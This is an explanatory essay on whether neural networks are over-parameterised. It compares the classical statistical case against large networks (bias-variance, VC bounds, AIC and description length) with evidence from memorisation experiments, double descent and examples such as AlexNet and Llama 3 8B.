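# Are neural networks over-parameterised? The classical charge of waste and the evidence that capacity is scarce

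## Four things "over-parameterised" can mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a program feeds data through the network and keeps changing the weights until the outputs improve. An over-parameterised network has more weights than some standard requires. The original standard, from classical statistics, was the amount of training data. By that standard, the image-recognition networks of the 2010s had far too many weights and should have done badly on new pictures, but they mostly did well. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, raise the opposite concern. They learn from far more text than their weights could store, so they seem to have too little capacity.

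Much of the disagreement comes from the word "over-parameterised". *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) collects several common definitions and finds no formal one that the whole field accepts. The debate conflates four standards for judging a network's size: the number of training examples, the smallest network that could do the same job, the information the job requires a network to hold, and the size that makes the best use of a fixed training budget.

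### Parameters, loss and error

The simplest case is a straight line, y = wx + b, which has two parameters, the slope w and the height b. The training program starts with arbitrary parameter values, makes predictions, and scores them with a loss, a number that is large when the predictions are bad. For a network that chooses among possible answers, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. If the logarithm is base 2, the loss is measured in bits, so a probability of 1/8 on the right answer gives a loss of 3 bits, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0. The program then calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, and moves to the next batch of data.

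Training error is the network's error on the data it learned from, and test error is its error on data it was not trained on. Only test error shows whether a network is useful, since a network that had only memorised the answers would have no training error. A network generalises if it does well on unseen data, and overfits if it does badly there because it has fitted accidents of its training data. *Deep learning* (2021), a survey of the theory, points out that people often use "overfitting" both for a suspiciously close fit and for the poor predictions they expect to follow from it. A network can fit its training data exactly and still predict well, so it is better to keep the word for cases where the close fit makes predictions worse. Fitting the training data exactly, including its noise, is called interpolation.

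A language model learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* (2026) gives the example of "persistent homology", which may become two whole-word tokens or several fragments. The model reads a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training raises the probability of the one that did. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token at each step.

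### The yardsticks

The oldest comparison is between the number of weights and the number of training examples. A curve with as many parameters as data points can pass through all of them, as a straight line can through two, so it fits the measurement errors too. With more parameters still, the data no longer determine their values. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) says that classical linear models tend to have fewer parameters than examples, while deep networks tend to have more and can fit the training set perfectly on most tasks. The bias-variance tradeoff, the classical account of models that are too rigid or too flexible, makes the worry about excess parameters precise.

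The ratio of parameters to training examples is a crude measure, though. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) called the number of parameters "just a rough guideline", and Wilson, in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), calls parameter counting "a poor proxy for model complexity". Both numbers in the ratio are easy to inflate. Copying every training example doubles the number of examples without adding information. Similarly, a model written as y = uvx has twice as many parameters as y = wx but can represent only the same lines.

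Some researchers therefore drop the ratio and call a model over-parameterised if it fits its training data exactly. *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (2021) uses this definition and accepts that it excludes some very large modern models. *Over-parameterization* (2022) objects that a straight line that happens to separate two groups of points also fits its data exactly, though it is hardly over-parameterised.

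*Over-parameterization* proposes another test, by which a model has too many parameters if it could lose some of them and still reach near-zero training loss. This makes the answer depend on the task and suggests comparing a network with the smallest one that could do it, but nobody knows how small that is. Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding tools for the smallest transformer (the standard design for language models) that could learn to add two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters, and Codex produced one with 1,644. Entrants in a public contest then got down to 62 for a trained network and 10 for one with weights worked out by hand. An AI research agent described in Ganesan (2026), *Infinity Machine*, has since produced an adder with 5 parameters that passed all 10,010 tests.

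By that last figure, the 6,080-weight network is more than a thousand times too big, although the network itself hasn't changed. The contest also shows that "smallest" can mean the smallest network that can represent addition or the smallest that can learn it. A hand-coded adder proves that a tiny network can represent addition, but training from a random start might never find those weights, so Papailiopoulos keeps separate records for trained and hand-coded networks. The totals also depend on the counting rules. A weight that the network reuses in several places counts once, and fixed codes for the position of each digit don't count at all, so the totals leave out some of the work that has moved from the weights into the design.

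Other tasks require the network to store a certain amount of information, which sets a minimum size however cleverly the network is designed. Suppose a network with 1,000 weights must learn the serial numbers of 500 machines, each a random 24-digit number. With two weights per example, it is over-parameterised by the example count, yet no setting of its weights can reproduce the list. Each serial number contains about 80 bits, so the list contains about 40,000, while 1,000 weights at 32 bits each can hold only 32,000. In practice the network would fall much further short, because trained networks store far fewer than 32 bits per weight. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates the capacity of GPT-style models at between 3.5 and 4 bits per parameter.

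Suppose the same 1,000-weight network is instead trained on a million examples to tell which of two numbers is larger. It has a thousand examples for every weight, so by the example count it looks under-parameterised. Yet two weights, +1 and −1, would be enough, because they give the difference between the numbers, and the sign of the difference shows which is larger.

A model is over-parameterised by the budget yardstick if a smaller model, trained on more tokens for the same money, would reach a lower loss. The cost of a training run grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade model size against training data, and some size in between gives the lowest loss. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated this compute-optimal size in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), and the usual rule of thumb from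 their work is about 20 tokens per weight. A model above that size may still use all of its weights.

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, shows how easily these measures are confused. It had 175 billion weights and learned from roughly 300 billion tokens. At under two tokens per weight, it was far too large for its compute budget, but it still had more tokens than weights. The review *Neural networks* (2023) nonetheless gives GPT-3 as an example of the growth that brought networks into the "over-parametrized regime", alongside the question of why such models do not overfit.

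### AlexNet and Llama 3 8B

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described the network now known as AlexNet, which sorted photographs into 1,000 classes and won that year's main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. According to the paper, the network had 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million labelled images. The layer sizes in the paper add up to about 61 million weights, some 38 million of them in a single layer.

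Meta released the language model Llama 3 8B in April 2024 and reported training it on up to 15 trillion tokens (Meta, 2024). The dimensions in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) give a total of 8.0 billion weights, so the sources support both of these figures too.

| | AlexNet | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | about 60 million | about 8 billion |
| Right answers in the training data | 1.2 million labels | 15 trillion tokens |
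| Answers per weight | 0.02 | about 1,900 |
| Possible answers each time | 1,000 classes | 128,000 tokens |
| Most information one answer can carry | 10 bits | 17 bits |

AlexNet had 50 weights for every training image, while Llama 3 8B had nearly 1,900 training tokens for every weight. The ratio of weights to data fell by a factor of more than 90,000. This contrast is behind the claim that language models are no longer over-parameterised, but it needs some care because a token and a labelled image are different kinds of data.

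AlexNet had to predict only each image's label, not the roughly 150,000 numbers that make up the image. A choice among 1,000 classes carries at most 10 bits. Krizhevsky and colleagues made this calculation and concluded that "10 bits of constraint" per image was too little to fix so many weights without considerable overfitting. Together, the labels supplied at most 12 million bits, a fifth of a bit per weight.

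A token could carry up to 17 bits, but most tokens are partly predictable from the preceding text, and only the unpredictable part adds information. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) includes a plain 238-million-weight language model whose uncertainty, after training on 100 billion tokens, was equal to a choice among about 12 equally likely tokens, or 3.6 bits per token. This figure is only a rough guide to Llama 3 8B, which is larger and so would predict text better, and which may split text into tokens differently. Still, at anything near 3.6 bits per token, the training text for Llama 3 8B supplied several thousand bits per weight, so the gap between the two networks remains when the data is measured in bits.

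Whether a model is over-parameterised by this measure depends on what counts as one example. Statistical theory usually treats examples as independent draws, which is reasonable for photographs but plainly wrong for neighbouring words in a sentence. Meta trained Llama 3 on sequences of 8,192 tokens. Counting each sequence as one example gives about 1.8 billion examples for 8 billion weights, which makes the model over-parameterised again. Neither count is the correct one. Bits are a better unit, though even they overstate what the network has to hold, since much of the surprise in text is random detail that a good model doesn't need to store.

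Llama 3 8B cannot interpolate its training text, whatever the choice of unit. Even if each of the 15 trillion tokens carried only one bit of surprise, an exact record would take 15 trillion bits, while 8 billion weights at 16 bits each hold only 128 billion. AlexNet, by contrast, had ample room in principle for every label in its training set.

A model is capacity-limited if more parameters would lower its error with everything else the same. AlexNet may well have been capacity-limited, even with 50 weights per training example. It overfitted badly until its designers added altered copies of the images and randomly switched off neurons during training. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that, with those measures in place, results kept improving as the network was made larger and trained longer. Size and training time changed together, so this doesn't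 quite show that more parameters alone would have helped, but it points that way. Removing any one of the middle layers, each with only about 1% of the weights, lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

Meta deliberately made Llama 3 8B too small for its compute budget. It estimated that the compute-optimal amount of training text for a model of this size was about 200 billion tokens, but used 75 times as much. By the rule of 20 tokens per weight, the optimal model for the same compute would have had nearly 80 billion weights. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers accept this inefficiency because a small model is cheaper to run once it has many users.

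### Matching the evidence to the yardsticks

In statistical theory, the starting point is the number of weights relative to the number of training examples. More refined versions replace the raw number of weights with the number of effective parameters, which counts the directions in which the data constrain the weights. Memorisation experiments also concern capacity relative to the number of examples. They test whether a network can fit every training example, even when the labels are random, but not whether its actual task requires that much capacity.

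Compression experiments remove weights from a trained network or store each one in fewer bits. If the network still works, its reduced size is an upper limit on the smallest size that would do. Such limits can fall a long way, as they did for the 10-digit adder. Experimenters find the compute-optimal size by training models of many sizes. If they also hold the data fixed, they can see directly whether a model is capacity-limited.

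Measurements of how many bits a network stores concern the information yardstick. So do tests of whether deployed models can recall rare facts, because a model must either store such a fact or get it wrong. Inspecting a network's internals doesn't produce a number to compare with any of the four yardsticks, but it can show whether a few weights do a job while the rest are unused, or whether many jobs share the same weights.

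Results that measure over-parameterisation in different ways cannot refute each other. For example, a trained network might lose half its weights without performing worse, and still have learned more if it had started with twice as many weights.

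## The statistical case that large networks waste parameters

By the early 1990s statisticians had a detailed account of why a method with too many parameters predicts badly. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) applied it to neural networks in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, asking, "How big a network should we employ?" To answer this, they split a network's error into bias and variance, and expected bias to fall and variance to rise as the network grows.

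### Bias and variance

Suppose many laboratories train the same kind of network, each on its own random sample of N examples from the same source. For a given input x, their networks will make somewhat different predictions. Write f for the prediction of one network and f̄ for the average prediction over all possible samples. Write g for the ideal prediction, which is the average correct answer for that input. The expected squared distance between a network and the ideal, with E meaning an average over training samples, is

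E[(f − g)²] = E[((f − f̄) + (f̄ − g))²]

= E[(f − f̄)²] + (f̄ − g)² + 2(f̄ − g) · E[f − f̄]

The last term is zero, because deviations from an average themselves average to zero. That leaves the variance, E[(f − f̄)²], and the squared bias, (f̄ − g)². If the answers are noisy, the noise adds further error that no network can remove.

For example, suppose the ideal prediction is 10, and three networks, each trained on a different sample, predict 9, 12 and 15. Their average is 12, so the squared bias is 4. The variance is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6. The squared bias and variance sum to 10, the average squared error, (1 + 4 + 25)/3.

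This result is algebraic and holds for any method of prediction. The claim about size needs a separate argument. A network with a single hidden unit (a neuron between the input and the output) can represent few functions, so even its average prediction across training samples is likely to be off. Adding hidden units reduces this bias. But a more flexible network also fits the chance features of its training sample more closely, so networks trained on different samples disagree more. If both effects hold, test error should first fall and then rise as the network grows, forming a U shape.

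When a linear regression fits p weights by least squares to N examples whose noise has variance σ², the variance of its predictions at those examples averages σ²p/N. A weight that does nothing useful therefore still adds σ²/N to the error. Baldi, in *Deep Learning Over-Parameterization* (2024), traces the rule that parameters should not outnumber data points to long experience with linear and logistic regression, and argues that the rule fails for deep networks.

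Neural networks have no such simple formula, so Geman and colleagues measured bias and variance directly. In one task, networks learned from 100 examples to tell which side of a wavy line a point lay on. With a sharp boundary, a network with 15 hidden units did best. When they blurred the boundary, so that some labels were a matter of chance, a single hidden unit did better, which fits the theoretical tradeoff between bias and variance.

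Their other test used images of handwritten digits, each a 16-by-16 grid of black and white pixels with a fifth of the pixels flipped at random. They trained up to 50 networks of each size on different sets of 200 digits. As the networks grew, bias fell and variance mostly rose, though it dipped in the largest ones. Geman and colleagues attributed the dip to incomplete training, since they had stopped each run at the point of lowest error.

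The largest network in this experiment, with 24 hidden units, had about 6,400 weights for 200 training digits, and even one hidden unit would have meant 277 weights. Weights therefore outnumbered examples throughout the experiment, with no dramatic effect. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, re-examined these measurements and concluded that they had never been strong evidence of a tradeoff in the number of parameters. In Neal's own experiments, both bias and variance fell as networks became wider.

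Geman and colleagues nevertheless concluded that a general-purpose learner could not make both bias and variance small on an interesting problem with a training set of reasonable size. They recommended building knowledge of the task into the machine. AlexNet partly followed that advice, because its convolutional layers reuse the same few weights at every position in an image. Its success therefore doesn't cleanly refute their argument, although most of its 60 million weights were in ordinary layers without that restriction.

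### The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension

Measuring variance takes many training sets, but a practitioner usually has only one. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed a theory that gives a guarantee from a single training set, whatever the source of the data.

If someone fixes a function in advance, its error on a random sample is a fair estimate of its true error. Training instead uses the sample to choose from a huge collection of functions, and in a large enough collection some will do well on the sample by luck. To be safe, a guarantee that sample error is close to true error has to hold for every function in the collection at once, a requirement known as uniform convergence.

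A network with continuously adjustable weights can represent infinitely many functions, but on m examples with yes-or-no labels, those functions can give at most 2^m different sets of answers. A collection of functions "shatters" a set of points if it can produce every possible labelling of them. The collection's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, is the size of the largest set it can shatter. Straight lines in the plane can split the three corners of a triangle in all eight possible ways but cannot split any set of four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3, the same as their number of parameters (two weights and a threshold). Once m exceeds d, the number of achievable labellings grows no faster than a power of m, far more slowly than 2^m, and with enough data it becomes very unlikely that any of the functions will score well by luck.

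Neal gives a standard version of the resulting bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the collection satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √( [8d ln(2em/d) + 8 ln(4/δ)] / m )

where e is about 2.718. The important quantity is m/d, the number of examples per unit of VC dimension.

Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, connected d to the number of weights. They studied networks of threshold units, which output either +1 or −1, and proved that a network with W weights and N units has a VC dimension of at most 2W log₂(eN). From this they worked out how many examples are enough. Suppose a network gets all but a fraction ε/2 of its training examples right. It will then almost certainly err on no more than a fraction ε of new examples, provided that

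m ≥ (32W/ε) ln(32N/ε)

Without its constants and logarithm, the bound is W/ε. For an error of 10%, that means about ten examples per weight. The engineer Bernard Widrow had already suggested this rule of thumb, and Baum and Haussler thought it worked fairly well in practice. For a network with 1,000 weights and 20 units, the rule gives 10,000 examples, while the theorem requires about 2.8 million. Baum and Haussler called the constant 32 an overestimate and suspected that the logarithm was unnecessary too.

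They also proved that a network with most of its weights at zero needs a number of training examples roughly proportional to the number of nonzero weights. This gave a statistical reason to delete weights, which the pruning method Optimal Brain Damage did a year later.

### Putting AlexNet into the bound

The bound covers only yes-or-no answers, so it could apply to a network of AlexNet's size that sorts photographs into two groups. If the network's VC dimension, d, is only as large as its number of weights, 60 million, then d is 50 times the number of training photographs, m, which is 1.2 million. The formula above does not apply here, because it requires m to be at least d. The version for this case allows for every possible labelling and adds √(16 ln 2), or about 3.3, to the training error. Even if the training error is zero, the upper limit on the error rate for new photographs is about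 330%, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

More data would lower the bound on the network's error, but slowly. Even with no training errors, it would take about 44 examples per weight to bring the bound below 100%, and nearly 230 per weight to bring it below 50%, the error rate of coin-tossing. To guarantee an error below 10%, a network of this size would need about 500 billion labelled photographs.

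Whether the bound is informative for Llama 3 8B depends on what counts as an independent example. The model had nearly 1,900 training tokens per weight. If every token counts and d is 8 billion, the bound puts the gap between training error and true error at about 20 percentage points for a yes-or-no question about the next token. But neighbouring tokens are not independent, and if each training sequence counts as one example instead, weights outnumber examples and the bound is again too loose to rule anything out.

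Baum and Haussler's upper bound guarantees that, with enough examples, a network that fits its training data will do well on new data. It does not imply that a network trained on fewer examples will do badly. For networks with one hidden layer, Baum and Haussler also proved that any learning algorithm given fewer than the order of W/ε examples will fail on "some distributions" of data. This is a worst-case result that shows only that such distributions exist, and photographs and speech may not resemble them.

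Specialists knew the limits of VC theory. Geman and colleagues called the sample sizes it gives "prohibitively large", but they also described the calculation as a kind of worst-case analysis. People often dropped this caution when they turned the theory into advice. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) quotes Vapnik in 1999 telling readers that they have to construct networks with a small VC dimension to avoid overfitting. The theorems show that a small VC dimension is one way to guard against overfitting, not that it is necessary.

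Better constants would not close the gap either. A network large enough to fit any labels can represent functions that match every training example and are wrong nearly everywhere else. A guarantee that covers every function the network can represent has to cover those too. *Deep learning* therefore argues that uniform convergence cannot account for deep networks that fit noisy data, and suggests that the training algorithm favours some of the perfectly fitting functions over others.

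### Charging a price for each parameter

Another line of work built the cost of parameters into the score used to choose between models. Geman and colleagues cite Hirotugu Akaike and Jorma Rissanen as researchers who tried to derive such penalties from first principles. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) is

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of parameters and L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the training data. The model with the lowest score wins. The reasoning is that fitting k parameters makes the training data look more probable than fresh data would, by about k units of ln L on average, and the penalty takes that advantage away. An extra parameter is worth having only if it raises ln L by more than 1, which is a saving of about 1.44 bits of loss over the whole training set.

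Rissanen's minimum description length principle treats a model as a way to compress data. The total description length is the number of bits needed to write down the model plus the number needed to write down the data using the model. In a common version, each parameter takes ½ log₂ m bits, because m examples can only determine its value to a limited precision. A parameter that doesn't help compress the data therefore makes the total description longer.

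AIC and minimum description length both rate AlexNet worse than guessing at random among the 1,000 classes. Its training labels contained at most 12 million bits, so no model could save more than that by predicting them. AIC's penalty for AlexNet's 60 million parameters is equivalent to about 87 million bits. With 1.2 million training examples, minimum description length adds about 10 bits per parameter, or 600 million bits in all.

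This result shows that the usual formulas do not carry over, because their derivations assume that the data fix each parameter fairly well. Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996) noted in *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?* that a version of AIC for neural networks depends on a single well-defined best fit and can be unreliable when there are several. Description length can avoid this problem, because the classical version charges a fixed number of bits per parameter only for convenience, and the principle does not require it. If a short code can describe 60 million weights, the model is simple in Rissanen's sense despite its size.

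### Large networks that did well anyway

In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman published a list of unanswered questions about neural networks, which *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reprints. He first asked, "Why don't heavily parameterized neural networks overfit the data?" and then asked what their effective number of parameters might be. So the mismatch between theory and practice was public well before AlexNet, and several people had already encountered it. Martin and Pittman, who trained networks to read hand-printed letters, reported in 1991 that limiting a network's capacity brought only marginal and inconsistent gains.

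In *Overfitting in Neural Nets* (2000), Caruana, Lawrence and Giles fitted a polynomial and a neural network to the same 21 noisy points from a smooth wave. The polynomial, of order 20, swung wildly between the points. The network had 50 hidden units and 151 weights, about seven times the number of points, yet it gave a good, smooth fit.

They then tried seven harder problems, including pronouncing English text and steering a car from camera images. The training sets had 100 to 1,000 examples, and the networks had from 2 to 800 hidden units, with up to about 100,000 weights. Networks that were too large did worse on only three of the seven problems, and by so little that it took many runs to confirm the difference. Making a network slightly too small generally did more harm than making it far too large.

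Early stopping, which means halting training when error on separate data stops improving, helped these networks avoid overfitting. Small networks needed it too. To see why it worked so well for large ones, the experimenters followed a network with 800 hidden units as it learned to pronounce text, and compared its predictions with those of the best smaller networks. Its predictions were closest first to those of the best 10-unit network, then the best 25-unit network, then the best 50-unit network, and so on. A large network stopped at the right time had therefore learned roughly what a smaller one would have learned.

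Caruana and colleagues explained this by the way training starts. The weights begin small and need many updates to become large, so the program reaches simple functions before complicated ones. When they switched from ordinary gradient descent to a faster method, conjugate gradient, on a small curve-fitting problem, training error fell further but the networks overfitted significantly. The bound from VC theory gives both methods the same guarantee, because the networks, the data and the VC dimension were the same and the bound does not depend on how the program searches.

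The networks trained by conjugate gradient also tended to have larger weights, which fits a theorem that Peter Bartlett had already proved. *For valid generalization* (1997) began from the observation that networks often did well with far fewer training examples than weights. The theorem's bound depends on A, a cap on the total magnitude of the weights feeding into any one unit, instead of the number of weights. It also counts a training example as correct only if the output is right by a clear margin. Under those conditions the bound stays finite however many hidden units the network has. The intuition is that a unit with small weights works on the nearly straight part of its S-shaped response, so a big network of such units behaves much like a linear model.

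Bartlett's result gave a reason for early stopping and weight decay, which practitioners already used and which both keep weights small. It supports measuring the size of a network's weights, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of how much data a deep network needs. The number of examples it requires grows as A to the power ℓ(ℓ + 1), where ℓ is the number of layers. Doubling A multiplies the requirement by 64 in a two-layer network, and by 2 to the power 72, or roughly 5 billion trillion, in a network with eight layers, the depth of AlexNet.

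Lawrence and colleagues found a different advantage of size. They generated data from a "teacher" network with 10 hidden units and random weights, so a student network with 10 hidden units could in principle copy it perfectly. They trained students with 10 to 50 hidden units for a fixed number of updates and deliberately did nothing to control overfitting. With 2,000 examples, the students with 40 hidden units did best on new data. With only 200 examples, the best student had 30 hidden units and 661 weights, even though a 10-unit student, with 221 weights, already had more weights than there were examples. All the students did rather badly on so little data, but those smaller than the teacher did even worse.

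They found the same pattern in a small test on real photographs, in which networks learned to recognise 10 people from five training pictures each. The largest network had 18,210 weights, or 364 for every training picture, and made the fewest errors on new pictures. Training all the networks for twice as long barely changed the result. There were only about 50 test pictures, so a single error changes the error rate by about 2 percentage points, and the exact rates don't mean much. But a rule against having more weights than training examples would have excluded every network in the comparison.

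None of the 10-unit students matched the teacher exactly, although a perfect solution existed. Lawrence and colleagues concluded that larger networks were easier to train, perhaps because extra weights give gradient descent more ways around places where it would otherwise get stuck. They expected the advantage to disappear if someone could train the small networks perfectly. They also examined the weights of students trained on a simpler version of the task and found that the surplus units contributed little to the learned function.

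## Networks that memorise their training data and still generalise

The oversized networks of the 1990s predicted well, but early stopping and small weights may have kept them from using most of their capacity. A modern image classifier could likewise have many parameters yet be unable, with ordinary training, to memorise its training set. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by training standard networks on images that had no relation to their labels.

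### Training on random labels

Most of their tests used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They replaced every label with a class drawn at random, so that a picture of a cat might be labelled a ship, and trained the same networks with the same settings. Each random label stayed fixed throughout training, so a network could fit the labels by memorising them, but nothing it memorised would help it classify a new picture.

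The table gives results for training without weight decay or altered copies of the images. Inception is a reduced version of a convolutional design from Google, and the plain network has three hidden layers of 512 units.

| Network | Weights | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | true | 100% | 85.8% |
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | random | 100% | 9.8% |
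| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | true | 100% | 76.1% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | random | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Plain network | 1.74 million | true | 100% | 52.4% |
| Plain network | 1.74 million | random | 100% | 10.5% |

Networks trained on random labels could do no better than guess on new pictures, but their training accuracy was surprisingly high. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones. The networks also fitted pictures made of pure noise. When the experimenters randomised a growing share of the labels, test error rose steadily but the networks still fitted every training label, so they had learned whatever pattern remained and memorised the rest. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes, a full-sized Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels with settings that nobody had adjusted for the task.

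This result rules out a family of explanations for why the networks do well on true labels. The small Inception network had the same design, training program and number of examples in both runs, but its accuracy fell by 14 percentage points between training and test with true labels and by 90 with random labels. A bound that depends only on what the two runs share must allow for the 90-point gap, so it cannot explain the 14-point one. Such bounds include those based on the VC dimension, on Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely a collection of functions can match coin-toss labels, and on uniform stability, which limits how much the trained network could change if someone replaced a single example.

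Deliberate regularisation was the other standard explanation for why networks generalise, but it explained less than expected. Switching it all off lowered the small Inception network's test accuracy from 89.1% to 85.8%. The drop on ImageNet was much larger, from 77.8% to 59.8%, but random guessing there gets only 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularisation helps but is not the main reason networks generalise. Weight decay did stop one network, the small AlexNet, from fitting random labels.

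Fitting random labels requires less capacity than it may seem to. A random choice among ten classes carries 3.3 bits, so 50,000 labels contain about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit for each weight in the small Inception network. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer can fit any labels on n examples with only 2n + d weights, where d is the number of inputs. Their construction uses d weights to turn each picture into a single number, then orders the pictures by that number. Each picture gets a hidden unit that switches on just before its place in the order, which takes n thresholds. The n output weights can then be set in the same order, each correcting the total for its own picture. For CIFAR-10 this is about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network. An exact fit therefore takes relatively few weights, and because the constructed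 network would be useless on new pictures, the ability to fit the data exactly is little evidence of how a network will generalise.

### Test error on both sides of exact fit

Small networks can follow the classical U-shaped curve, while very large ones can fit all their training data and still predict well. To see what happens in between, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) trained models of many sizes in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. In one experiment, they trained networks with a single hidden layer on 4,000 images of handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs, one per digit, so it had to match 40,000 target values. As the networks grew, test error fell, rose to a peak at about 40,000 weights (roughly 50 hidden units), and then fell again. The paper named this pattern double descent.

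The peak was most pronounced in a simpler model, a two-layer network whose first layer stays random while training adjusts only the second. With 10,000 training digits and 10,000 random features, the model had just enough features to fit its data, and it could not classify new digits at all. Adding more features improved it until it beat the best of the small models, and the limit of infinitely many features performed best.

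Belkin and colleagues suggested that earlier researchers had missed the pattern because the peak is narrow and early stopping hides it. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* that some had seen it. In 1989 Vallet and colleagues found the same peak in experiments on artificial data, varying the number of examples instead of the number of weights. In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved for particular settings that error falls as these two numbers move apart. Robert Duin published similar curves for real data in 2000. Some of this early work also studied support vector machines, which separate classes by the widest possible margin, and found no peak. Whether a peak appears at exact fit therefore depends on the training method as well as the number of weights.

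In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the pattern in modern deep networks. They varied the layer width of ResNet18, a common image-recognition network, and trained each version for 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10. When they made 15% of the training labels wrong, test error peaked at the width where the network could just fit the training set. With correct labels, test error only plateaued there, and the plateau grew into a peak as they added label noise.

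Nakkiran and colleagues found a peak in the error rate on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, without adding any noise. Using a similar set-up, Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, found a peak in test loss, but the error rate peaked only when they corrupted 20% of the labels. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) also reports that a peak is not universal in deep learning, and that noise makes it taller and moves it towards larger networks. Deliberate mislabelling therefore accounts for much of the drama in the published curves. Nakkiran and colleagues regard noise as a stand-in for difficulty, since labels that follow a rule too complicated for the network to learn would have the same effect.

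*Deep Double Descent* (2019) proposed locating the peak in test error by "effective model complexity", the largest number of examples that a given training procedure can fit almost perfectly. The peak occurs when this number is close to the number of training examples. Effective model complexity depends on training time as well as size, because longer training lets the same network fit more examples. Test error can therefore fall, rise and fall again as a large enough network trains. More data moves the peak towards larger models, so some models do worse with more examples. In a German-to-English translation task, transformers of certain sizes did worse with 18,000 sentence pairs than with 4,000. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes the same effect in a much simpler model. Effective model complexity is still a rough measure. Its cut-off for "almost perfectly", 10% training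 error, is a rule of thumb, and there is no formula for the width of the range around the peak where test error can rise.

Where a real network sits on the curve also depends on what counts as a fit. Belkin and colleagues reasoned that ImageNet, with about a million pictures and a thousand outputs for each, may take a billion weights to interpolate. Most image networks are smaller, so Belkin and colleagues suggested that the classical U-shaped curve might describe these networks better. The Inception network of Zhang and colleagues got 99.5% of the true ImageNet training labels right with tens of millions of weights. The two statements are compatible because ranking the right class first is much easier than matching all thousand target values exactly.

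### The smallest weights that fit

Even linear regression can produce both the peak and the second descent. Suppose a scale gives readings of 4 and 2 kilograms for an object that weighs 3, so the errors are +1 and −1. A linear model predicts each reading from up to three features. The first is always 1, and its coefficient serves as the estimate of the object's mass. The second is the change in room temperature, which is 0 for the first reading and 0.1 for the second. The third is a coin toss, which is +1 for the first reading and −1 for the second. Neither the temperature nor the coin affects the scale.

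With one weight, the model cannot fit both readings, and least squares gives their average, 3. With two weights, only one solution fits both. The first weight must be 4, and the second must be −20, because it has to lower the prediction by 2 through a feature whose value is only 0.1. With three weights, infinitely many solutions fit exactly. The minimum-norm solution is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, and the "length" in the table is the square root of that sum. The last column gives the prediction for a new reading with a temperature change of 1 and a coin toss of +1, whose correct value is 3.

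| Weights in the model | Their values | Length | Fitted readings | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 and 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4, −20 | 20.4 | 4 and 2 | −16 |
| 3 | 2.995, 0.100, 1.005 | 3.2 | 4 and 2 | 4.1 |

The model with two weights has just enough to fit the two readings exactly, and it can fit the noise only by putting a large weight on a feature that barely varies. Adding a third feature, a coin flip that is useless for prediction, lets the model fit the readings just as exactly with far smaller weights, and the new prediction is off by about 1 instead of 19. This works because the coin happened to land differently for the two readings. With many extra features, some will nearly always differ between the examples.

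Nobody has to ask for the smallest weights. Gradient descent on a linear model adds a multiple of some training example's inputs at every step. If the weights start at zero, they always remain a combination of the training inputs, and only one such combination fits the data exactly. Zhang and colleagues show that this is the minimum-norm solution. If X is the table of inputs with one row per example, and y is the list of answers, the solution is

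w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

There is an exact formula for the damage from noise when the p features are independent, equally variable and normally distributed. The classical σ²p/n is an average over the n training inputs. At new inputs the variance is

σ²p/(n − p − 1) when p is less than n − 1, and

σ²n/(p − n − 1) when p is more than n + 1.

In linear regression with 100 examples, label noise of variance σ² adds about σ² to the test error with 50 weights, 10σ² with 90 and 11σ² with 110. The added error falls back to about σ² at 200 weights and to 0.11σ² at 1,000. Adding weights beyond the peak reduces this error because the same noise is spread over more of them. Belkin and colleagues also saw the weights shrink as they added random features to a model fitted through ten points. The length of the weight vector, adjusted for the number of features, was about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000,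 and the curve fitted with 4,000 was visibly smoother.

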